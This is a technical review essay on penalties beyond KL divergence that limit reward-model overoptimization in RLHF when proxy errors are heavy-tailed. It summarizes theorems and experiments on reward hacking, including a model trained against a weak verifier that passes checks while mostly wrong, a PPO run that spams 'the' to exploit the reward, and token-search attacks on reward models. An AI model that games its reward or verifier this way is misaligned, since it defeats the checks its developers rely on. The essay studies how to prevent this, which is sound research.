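# Regularizers beyond KL divergence for limiting overoptimization when proxy errors are heavy-tailed

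## Proxy errors, their tails, and what a regularizer controls

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training raises the scores that the reward model gives to the language model's answers. This score is a proxy for the true reward, which is what the designers want but cannot measure directly. The proxy error is the proxy reward minus the true reward, and training that strongly optimizes the proxy tends to move towards outputs where this error is large and positive.

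To limit overoptimization, developers keep the system close to a reference policy, the trusted behaviour from which training starts. (A policy assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation.) They subtract from the reward a regularizer, a penalty that grows as the new policy departs from the reference, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. How much protection the KL penalty gives depends on how fast the probability of large errors falls with their size. If the probability falls slowly, the KL penalty can be too weak and a different penalty may be necessary. The same problem affects proposals to train assistants on an estimate of a person's empowerment, roughly how much influence that person's actions have over what happens next.

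### Overoptimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, set out the standard procedure formally. The reference policy usually comes from supervised fine-tuning, that is, further training on example answers. It produces two responses to each prompt and a person marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns these marks into rewards by assuming that

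P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))),

and the developers choose the reward function r that makes the recorded preferences most likely. They then look for the policy π that maximizes the average, over its own outputs y, of

proxy reward(y) − λ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π₀ is the reference policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Overoptimization is the regime in which true reward falls as proxy reward continues to rise. Practitioners had often seen it, but measuring it takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. Because the gold model could score any output, they used its score as the true reward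 and tracked it throughout optimization, finding that it rose, peaked and then fell.

Two formulas describe the curve, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward is d(A − B·d). For reinforcement learning, it is d(A − B log d). The constants A and B depend on the size of the proxy model and its dataset. The gold reward peaks at d = A/(2B) for best-of-n and d = exp(A/B − 1) for reinforcement learning. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the whole gain is gone once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it continued to hold up to n = 60,000.

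They also found that, in their reinforcement learning runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL, whatever the strength of the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, so it is only suggestive. The rise and fall in quality looks more general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and measures quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. A simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

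What kind of error makes the true reward fall? Suppose the true reward follows a normal distribution and the error is independent normal noise. Gao and colleagues show that the true reward then gets a fixed share of every gain in proxy reward, namely

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error).

If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of each gain in proxy reward is real. The share is never negative, so noise of this kind slows progress without reversing it. The observed fall in true reward must therefore come from noise with a different distribution, or from a proxy whose relation to the true reward breaks down on unfamiliar outputs. The paper attributes most of the fall to this breakdown and gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length well past the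 point where it helps.

### Where the error comes from

One cause of proxy error is too little data, and Huang and colleagues treat overoptimization as a problem of this kind. Human labels cover only some of the outputs a policy might produce, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. They measure the problem with a coverage coefficient, which is high when a policy favours outputs that the reference policy rarely produced. This coverage error shrinks with more labels, especially fresh labels on the new policy's outputs.

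Collecting more comparisons can be a slow way to raise true reward, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how the best achievable gain in true reward depends on the number of comparisons M and the KL budget K, the largest divergence the policy may reach. In their model, the gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. They therefore advise raising the budget in step with log M, because a tighter budget leaves improvement unused and a looser one risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, but for the smallest proxy a plain log M did about as well, so the square root is not firmly established.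 Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the square root of log M by only about 40 per cent.

The other cause is misspecification, in which the proxy is the wrong measure however much data there is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, but a policy optimized for average speed parks autonomous cars across the motorway on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. The simulator computes average speed exactly, so more data would not change the outcome.

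Learned rewards can also be misspecified. Labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and a reward model trained on more of their labels then reproduces the mistake more precisely. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their study, because their gold model is correct by definition. The same limitation applies to Aouad and colleagues, whose comparisons all derive from the gold reward. Both studies therefore measure only coverage error. A guarantee that improves as the dataset grows addresses coverage error, but it does not protect against misspecification unless it also limits how far the policy can move towards outputs that the proxy scores wrongly.

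### Light and heavy tails

The tail of an error X is the probability P(X > x) for large x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition: X is heavy-tailed if exp(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity with x for every positive t, which means the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise, X is light-tailed. The probability is taken over outputs from the reference policy, so the tail describes how often very large errors occur before any optimization.

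Most of what follows uses three families of distributions. The normal distribution is light-tailed. The Weibull distribution has P(X > x) = exp(−x^θ) for positive x, and is light-tailed when θ ≥ 1 and heavy-tailed when θ < 1. The Pareto distribution has P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x above 1. It is always heavy-tailed, and a smaller exponent a, called the tail index, means a heavier tail.

| Error distribution | P(X > 10) | P(X > 1,000) | Finite moments |
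|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 8 × 10^−24 | below 10^−200,000 | all |
| Weibull, θ = 1 (exponential) | 5 × 10^−5 | 5 × 10^−435 | all |
| Weibull, θ = 1/2 | 0.04 | 2 × 10^−14 | all |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 0.001 | 10^−9 | orders below 3 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 0.03 | 3 × 10^−5 | orders below 1.5 |

The moment of order k is the average of X^k. For a Pareto distribution it is finite only when k is less than a, so the mean, a/(a − 1), exists when a is above 1, and the variance, a/((a − 1)²(a − 2)), exists when a is above 2. A heavy-tailed Weibull error is milder because every moment is finite and only the average of exp(tX) is infinite. A penalty that works for Weibull errors may therefore still fail for Pareto ones. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove their results for the sub-Weibull class, whose tails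 are no heavier than a Weibull's up to constants. This class excludes all Pareto errors.

A real reward model scores texts of limited length, so its scores are bounded and their distribution cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Where a theorem has an infinite error, the corresponding error in practice is as large as the bound allows, which may still be harmful.

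### The density ratio and what it costs

Every regularizer considered here works through one quantity, the density ratio

w(y) = π(y) / π₀(y),

which is how many times more likely an output is under the optimized policy than under the reference policy. Its average under the reference policy is always 1, so raising some ratios above 1 means lowering others. The regularizers differ in what they charge for a large ratio.

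KL divergence is the average of log w under the optimized policy. Chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, although some papers use half of this. It also equals the average of w under the optimized policy, minus 1. That average is the coverage coefficient of Huang and colleagues. Chi-squared divergence grows much faster with w than KL divergence does. For each unit of probability that the optimized policy gives to an output, a ratio of 10 adds 2.3 to the KL divergence and 9 to the chi-squared divergence, while a ratio of 1,000 adds 6.9 and 999. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of log w, with the KL penalty growing linearly and the chi-squared penalty growing exponentially.

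Rényi divergence joins these into one family. Its order α sets how much weight large ratios get:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log( average under π₀ of w^α ).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + chi-squared) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of policy to reference probability as α goes to infinity. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) shows that it never decreases as α rises, so a limit at one order is also a limit at every lower order. For example, a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 guarantees a KL divergence of at most log 1.1, or about 0.095. A limit on KL divergence does not similarly limit chi-squared divergence, because if the reference policy has rare enough outputs, a KL divergence of 0.1 is compatible with a chi-squared divergence of any size.

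Hard limits apply to each output separately instead of averaging over outputs. A ratio cap requires w(y) ≤ C for every output, which is equivalent to keeping the Rényi divergence of infinite order at or below log C. A support constraint bans outputs to which the reference policy gives zero probability, or less than a set threshold. It does not cap the ratio for the remaining outputs, so the policy could put nearly all its probability on an output just above the threshold. Banning only zero-probability outputs adds nothing to KL, chi-squared or Rényi penalties of order 1 and above, because these are already infinite for any policy that gives such an output positive probability.

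For an agent that acts over many steps, the same definitions apply to its occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions it visits over time.

### From ratios to damage

Optimization changes the average error by the sum, over all outputs, of the change in probability times the error. Taking the reference probability out of each term gives

change in average error = average under π₀ of (w − 1) × error.

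Laidlaw and colleagues use the same step, applied to a rescaled error, in their proof justifying a chi-squared penalty. The change in true reward is the change in proxy reward minus the change in average error, so overoptimization begins when the average error grows faster than the proxy reward. Suppose the reference policy gives one bad answer with probability 0.01, the proxy overrates that answer by 50 points, and all other answers have no error. A policy that triples the bad answer's probability raises the average error by 0.01 × 2 × 50 = 1 point, so the change in true reward is 1 point less than the change in proxy reward.

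The identity holds whether the error comes from poor coverage or misspecification. An error that is the same for every output does no harm, because w − 1 averages to zero under the reference policy. The error does harm when the ratio w tends to be high where the error is high.

Consider a policy whose ratio rises linearly with the error, w = 1 + c(error − mean error), with c small enough to keep the ratio from going negative. By the identity, this policy raises the average error by c times the variance. For a Pareto error with tail index above 2, the increase is finite and shrinks with c. If the index is 2 or less (but above 1, so that the mean exists), the increase is infinite for every positive c. A penalty with a finite budget then excludes this policy only if the policy's divergence is also infinite. More generally, a regularizer bounds the increase in average error only if it limits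 the ratio strongly enough for the error's tail, and Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit is too weak for every heavy-tailed error.

### Three cases for comparing the penalties

Three invented cases put the penalties on a common footing.

(a) Suppose a harmful event has probability one in a million under the reference policy. How likely can it become under a policy that stays within the budget?

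(b) The proxy error has a Pareto distribution with tail index 3 under the reference policy. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75.

(c) The proxy error has a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5. Its mean is 3 and its variance is infinite.

For (b) and (c), the question is how far a policy within the budget can raise the average error above its mean under the reference policy. These are worst cases, in which the policy uses its whole budget to increase error and none of it to increase true reward. The budget is 0.1 for every divergence unless stated otherwise, while hard limits use a cap or threshold instead. The mean errors of 1.5 and 3 do no harm in themselves, since a constant error drops out of the identity. An output as rare as the event in (a), one in a million, has an error above 100 in (b) and above 10,000 in (c).

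## The KL penalty and why heavy tails defeat it

In cases (b) and (c), a KL budget of 0.1 puts no limit on the average error. This follows from the first theorem of Kwa and colleagues, which states that for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

### A large error for almost no KL divergence

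The proof builds such a distribution. Let q be the probability, under the reference policy, that the error exceeds a threshold t. Adding a constant to the error doesn't affect the argument, so we can assume its mean is zero. For a chosen number c, the new distribution raises the probability of exceeding t from q to c/t. It multiplies the probability of every outcome above t by one factor and scales down the rest by another so that the total stays 1. The density ratio then takes only two values, one above the threshold and one below it.

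First, the mean. The change moves probability c/t − q from outcomes below t to outcomes above t, so

rise in mean = (c/t − q) × (mean above t − mean below t).

The mean above t is greater than t, and the mean below t is negative because the overall mean is zero. The rise is therefore more than (c/t − q) × t = c − tq. For any distribution with a finite mean, tq goes to zero as t grows, so in the limit the rise is at least c.

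Second, the KL divergence, which has one term for each value of the ratio:

(1 − c/t) · log( (1 − c/t) / (1 − q) ) + (c/t) · log( (c/t) / q ).

The first term goes to zero because c/t and q both do. The second is at most (c/t) · log(1/q). By the definition of heavy-tailed, q eventually exceeds exp(−a·t) for every positive a, so log(1/q) is eventually smaller than a·t, and the second term is smaller than (c/t) · a·t = a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence goes to zero. Choosing c above M and then t large enough completes the proof.

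In case (b), take t = 10^6, which the error exceeds with probability 10^−18 under the reference policy, and raise that probability to 10^−5. The KL divergence is

10^−5 × log(10^−5 / 10^−18) − 10^−5 ≈ 0.0003 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. With tail index 3, errors above t average 1.5t, so the mean error rises by 10^−5 × 1.5 × 10^6 = 15. The same shift of probability has a very different price under other tails:

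| Error distribution | P(X > 10^6) under the reference | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−1,000,000) | 10 | 10 |
| Weibull, θ = 1/2 | exp(−1,000) | 0.01 | 10 |
| Pareto, a = 3 (case b) | 10^−18 | 0.0003 | 15 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 (case c) | 10^−9 | 0.00008 | 30 |

A stronger penalty does not solve the problem, because for every coefficient λ there is some threshold t at which the gain exceeds the penalty. To cancel a gain of 15 that adds 0.0003 nats of KL divergence, λ would have to exceed 50,000. At t = 10^9, moving a probability of 10^−8 produces the same gain but adds only about 4 × 10^−7 nats, so λ would have to exceed 35 million.

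### Language-model policies

Theorem 1 is about distributions of a single number, but a language model chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, assuming that each choice appends a token to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold in ordinary RLHF.

The construction multiplies the probability of every text that scores above t by one factor and the probability of every other text by another. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over texts equals that between the distributions over scores, which Theorem 1 lets us make as small as we like. The corresponding policy gives each next token its probability under the new distribution, given the text so far. The KL divergences at the separate tokens add up to the total,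 so they are small too. Applying the penalty to an occupancy measure has the same problem, because the weakness is in KL divergence itself.

What happens to the true reward under such a policy? Theorem 2 covers light-tailed quantities, and there a small KL divergence does force a small change in the mean. One way to see this is a standard inequality that holds for every positive s:

mean under the new policy ≤ (KL + log(average under π₀ of exp(sX))) / s.

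If X is light-tailed, the average of exp(sX) is finite for some positive s, so the inequality gives a finite limit. For example, with a KL budget of 0.1, the mean of a standard normal error can rise by at most 0.45, and the mean of an exponential error with mean 1 by at most 0.52. The inequality gives no limit when X is heavy-tailed, because the average of exp(sX) is then infinite for every positive s.

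Suppose the true reward is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed. As the KL divergence shrinks, the proxy reward can still grow without limit (Theorem 3), while the true reward approaches that of the reference policy (Theorem 2). Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

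Such a policy would be hard to catch by sampling. In the example above, it behaves like the reference policy on all but one output in 100,000, so a tester who read 10,000 outputs would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a bad one.

If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the mean true reward can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Theorem 4 establishes this for the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence, provided that the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, and that the proxy has a continuous distribution. This policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(proxy reward / λ). Since the proxy is the sum of true reward and error, the factor is a product of one term for each, and independence means that the distribution of true reward is reweighted only by its own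 term, exp(true reward / λ). If the true reward is standard normal under the reference policy, for example, its mean under the optimal policy is 1/λ.

"Light-tailed" must be defined more strictly here than usual. If the error is exponential with mean 1, no best policy exists when λ is 1 or less, because increasing the error alone can then raise the penalized score without limit. The result holds for tails that fall faster than every exponential, such as the normal distribution's.

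### Selecting for a high score

To test whether the failure is specific to KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues drop the penalty and condition on the proxy reward being above a threshold t, as if an agent picked at random among all the outputs that score above t. Theorems 5 and 6 describe the limit as t grows if error and true reward are independent.

In Theorem 5, the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, almost certainly only one of them is responsible. The true reward's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. The average true reward of the selected outputs then falls back to its average over all outputs. In Theorem 6, the error's tail is light enough that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, and the true reward is unbounded. The average true reward of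 the selected outputs then grows without limit.

Suppose an output passes selection only if its proxy reward, the sum of its true reward and an error, exceeds 1,000. An output with true reward 10 then needs an error above 990, and one with true reward 0 needs an error above 1,000. If the errors follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with index 3, the first output is only 3 per cent more likely to pass than the second, so selection barely favours better outputs. Under a standard normal distribution, which has light tails, the first output is more than 10^4,000 times as likely to pass.

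These results hold in the limit, but real optimization is finite. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536, repeating each setting 100 times. Where the error had a finite standard deviation, they made the standard deviation of the true reward twice as large. With normal errors, true reward kept rising with n. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose and then declined. In five of these six settings, the decline began at an n of about 100 to 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, true reward never rose noticeably above zero. So mild optimization can still help when errors are heavy-tailed, but how far it can go before true reward declines depends on the tails.

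### Why bounded harm is different

KL divergence does better in case (a), the harmful event with probability one in a million. The highest probability p that a policy can give the event within the budget solves

p · log(p / 10^−6) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p) / (1 − 10^−6) ) = 0.1,

which gives p of about 1.2 per cent. That is a 12,000-fold increase, but the event remains uncommon, and if the harm it does has a fixed size then the expected harm is at most 1.2 per cent of that size.

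The allowed probability depends only weakly on how rare the event was to begin with. In case (b), rarer errors are also larger, and their size grows much faster than the allowed probability falls:

| Error exceeded, case (b) | Probability under the reference | Highest probability within 0.1 nats | Error × highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.47% | 47 |
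| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.29% | 2,900 |

A KL limit therefore controls how often bad events happen, but it controls the expected damage only if something else limits how bad a single event can be.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a setting that has such a limit. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, gives each answer a score of 1 or 0. The proxy error on one answer cannot exceed 1, so Theorem 1 does not apply. The danger is that accepted errors, which are wrong answers that pass the check, become common.

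Their analysis of the KL penalty first bounds the KL divergence, then uses that bound to limit accepted errors. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the penalized reward never falls, so the penalty, λ times the KL divergence, can't exceed the gain in reward. If a share A of answers is accepted at the start, that gain is at most 1 − A, so the KL divergence is at most (1 − A)/λ. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of accepted errors can then change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

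For a KL divergence of 0.1, the limit is 22 percentage points. This is much looser than the exact 1.2 per cent in case (a) because it has to hold for common events as well as rare ones. At ordinary penalty strengths, the limit may be too loose to rule anything out. With λ = 0.1 and half of the answers accepted at the start, the first step allows a KL divergence of 5, and the second then limits the change in probability to about 1.6, which is no restriction because a probability can't change by more than 1.

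The penalty also has no influence on the direction of the change. Moya and colleagues imagine two tasks with the same verifier, where the correct answers in one are the accepted errors in the other. The verifier's scores, the reference policy and the KL penalty are the same in both tasks, so training is too. Any update that reduces accepted errors in one task therefore reduces correct answers in the other. So no penalty computed from the policy and the verifier alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers. Some information about correctness has to come from elsewhere, and they propose getting it by auditing a sample of accepted answers.

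Their language-model experiment shows that optimizing a bounded reward can still fail badly. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 40 per cent answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of training without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When a quarter of accepted answers were audited, 95.2 per cent were correct. A model that makes accepted errors 30 per cent of the time needs a KL divergence of only about 1 nat to make them 97 per cent of the time. A KL penalty therefore protects against bounded harms that the reference policy seldom causes, but protects much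 less against those it already causes often.

### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Whether Theorem 1 matters for learned rewards depends on how heavy-tailed their errors are. Nobody can observe those errors directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards instead. A light-tailed reward is good evidence of a light-tailed error, but not proof, since two heavy tails could in principle cancel.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens, sampled from the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random text looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on the chat model's responses. Starling's scores on random text had an upper tail that was heavier than a normal distribution's and included an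 outlier, but the data were consistent with a light tail. They give more weight to the results on sampled responses, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that produces random tokens.

Taking 16,000 samples reveals little about events much rarer than one in 16,000, and the bad policy in the example above exploits errors with probability 10^−18. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring text directly, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an attack method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score. The best text it found scored 2.24, and the chat model's chance of writing it was about exp(−1,340). A policy that produced this text 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the KL penalty would easily discourage it.

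The reward models looked light-tailed, which I think is decent evidence, but only about two models and one search method. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences. Zhang and colleagues later found that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts but can give heavy-tailed rewards when an attack searches over tokens.

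The measurements suggest that errors are light-tailed, and such errors are harmless if they are independent of true reward, yet Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent. Outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike, so that true reward falls as error rises.

Even a light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of true reward can limit the gains from optimizing a proxy. Suppose the true reward is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with variance 4. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from the noisy region, so selecting for them gives a true reward of at most about 1, however high the threshold. If the error were independent of the true reward, the true reward would keep growing as the threshold rose. Light-tailed error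 therefore does not guarantee safety, and the success of RLHF so far needs some explanation beyond the KL penalty.

### Would training find the bad policies?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist, but not that training will reach one. When the objective is proxy reward minus a KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow large, in which case the true reward could grow as well.

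Two variations make the bad outcome more likely. In the first, the objective applies a function with an upper limit to the average proxy reward. Once the result is near that limit, the policy can gain only by reducing the KL divergence, which returns the true reward to the reference level. In the second, which is common in practice, developers adjust the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how severely. With the KL divergence fixed, the policy can make its exploits more severe if it also makes them less frequent or lowers the quality of its answers. When the proxy reward is already large, the policy loses less by lowering quality.

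One experiment deliberately produced this failure by fine-tuning Pythia 1B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model stood in for the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to steer the KL divergence towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. By the end, the word dominated its answers and the proxy reward had passed 10^9. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such a policy when one exists. Because the error was built in by hand, the experiment doesn't show how often real reward models contain such errors.

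Clipping the reward, which means replacing every score above a ceiling with the ceiling, would have prevented this. It bounds the error, so a KL limit can control it. If clipping caps the error in case (b) at 100, a policy with a KL budget of 0.1 can raise the mean error by only about 1.3. The ceiling has to be low, though, because with a cap of 10,000 the same budget lets the policy raise the mean error by at least 47.

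Clipping introduces a new misspecification when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Clipping does little harm where extreme scores carry no extra value, and researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped changes in score to between −1 and 1.

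### The KL term in current training

Developers still use KL penalties, though less uniformly than a few years ago. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty as standard in RLHF but notes that recent recipes for tasks with rule-based rewards have dropped it, citing the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of openly released models. The penalty slows training and may not improve results. Ackermann and colleagues warn that leaving it out risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge. They instead penalize the size of the reward's gradient, to steer training away from sharp peaks in the proxy.

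Recipes from April to June 2026 differ on whether to include a KL penalty, and the reasons vary. Most of them use GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses a KL coefficient of 0.1 expressly to prevent overoptimization. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, uses a KL term to prevent degraded language, drifting format and "exploitative outputs". *TEMPO* (2026), on testing forecasts against past data, uses a coefficient of 0.05 to prevent mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety.

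In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the KL term of the GRPO baseline compares the policy with the recent version that generated the training data, not with a fixed reference. Without this term, training collapsed when rewards were sparse. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training recipe for science and mathematics problems, has no KL term because the reference model would not fit in the memory of two GPUs alongside the model being trained.

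These few, fairly small training runs are not enough to establish how common the KL term is across the industry. They do show that including the term in a recipe is weak evidence that anyone has considered large proxy errors, because it can be worth having for training stability however heavy the tail of the error is. A developer may also drop it for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of memory.

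## The chi-squared penalty on visited states

KL divergence penalizes large density ratios too weakly, and chi-squared divergence penalizes them much more. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee a minimum gain in true reward if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. They apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, so the guarantee also covers agents that act over many steps. The guarantee requires the proxy to have finite variance, so it covers case (b) but not case (c).

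### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

A definition of reward hacking has to distinguish a flawed proxy from one that was never reasonable. Few people would call it hacking if an agent did very badly by maximizing the negative of the true reward. The definition also can't require a nearly perfect proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that under one earlier definition, a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, and real proxies almost never do.

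A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is a positive number r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Overoptimization can begin earlier, while the optimized policy still earns more true reward than the reference policy.

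Correlation is a fairly weak requirement because the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches, such as autonomous cars parked across every on-ramp. Learned rewards can also meet this requirement. If a reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε.

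### The guarantee

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Call the true reward Z and the proxy Z' on this scale. Each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and the average of their product is r. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for is Z' − rZ, with

variance of (Z' − rZ) = 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².

By the identity in the first section, the change in the average of Z' − rZ equals the average under π₀ of (w − 1)(Z' − rZ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of w − 1 is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

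proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √( (1 − r²) · χ² ).

Rearranging gives Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues:

( J(π, R) − J(π₀, R) ) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ ( J(π, R') − J(π₀, R') ) / σ_R' − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

Here R is the true reward, R' is the proxy, J(π, R) is the average of R over the occupancy measure of π, and σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. The divergence compares the occupancy measures of π and π₀. The policy must also never visit a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits.

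Suppose r = 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, so the square root is 0.6. If the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If the proxy reward has risen by only 0.5, the lower bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

By the same inequality, the proxy gain can never exceed √χ² standard deviations. A policy therefore gets a guarantee only if it achieves a share √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain that its divergence allows. This share rises as the proxy's correlation weakens, from 60 per cent at r = 0.8 to 87 per cent at r = 0.5 and 98 per cent at r = 0.2.

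The theorem leads to a training objective:

maximize J(π, R') − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R' · √(1 − r²).

A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The lower bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximizes the bound can't have lower true reward than the reference policy. Huang and colleagues also use a chi-squared penalty in their preference-optimization method, χPO, where the motivation is poor coverage.

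Maximizing the bound may not increase true reward, though. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Much of the proxy's variation comes from starting conditions that the agent cannot influence, so even its best policy captures too little of that variation to make the bound positive. In other environments they construct, maximizing the bound gives the best possible true reward.

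### The three cases

Applied directly to the proxy error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

rise in average error ≤ √( χ² × variance of error ).

In case (b), the variance is 0.75, so a policy with a chi-squared budget of 0.1 can raise the average error by at most √0.075, or about 0.27. A KL budget of the same size gave no limit. A policy whose ratio rises linearly with the error, w = 1 + 0.365(error − 1.5), reaches the chi-squared limit.

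In case (a), the harmful event can reach a probability of about 0.03 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent under the KL budget. More generally, an event with a very small probability q can reach about √(0.1q). Whether the expected damage stays small then depends on whether √q falls faster than the size of the error grows:

| Error exceeded | Case (b): highest probability | Error × probability | Case (c): highest probability | Error × probability |
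|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.03 | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^−7 | 0.003 | 0.03% | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10^−10 | 0.0003 | 10^−5 | 10 |

In case (c), the errors grow faster. The shift from the KL example, which raises the probability of an error above t = 10^6 from 10^−9 to 10^−5, now uses the whole budget of 0.1 but still adds 30 to the average error. At t = 10^10, the same budget allows a rise of 300. The rise grows without limit, as the fourth root of t. Theorem 5.1 does not apply here either, because correlation is undefined for a proxy with infinite variance. Errors this heavy-tailed call for a penalty that penalizes large ratios even more heavily, such as a Rényi divergence of an order well above 2.

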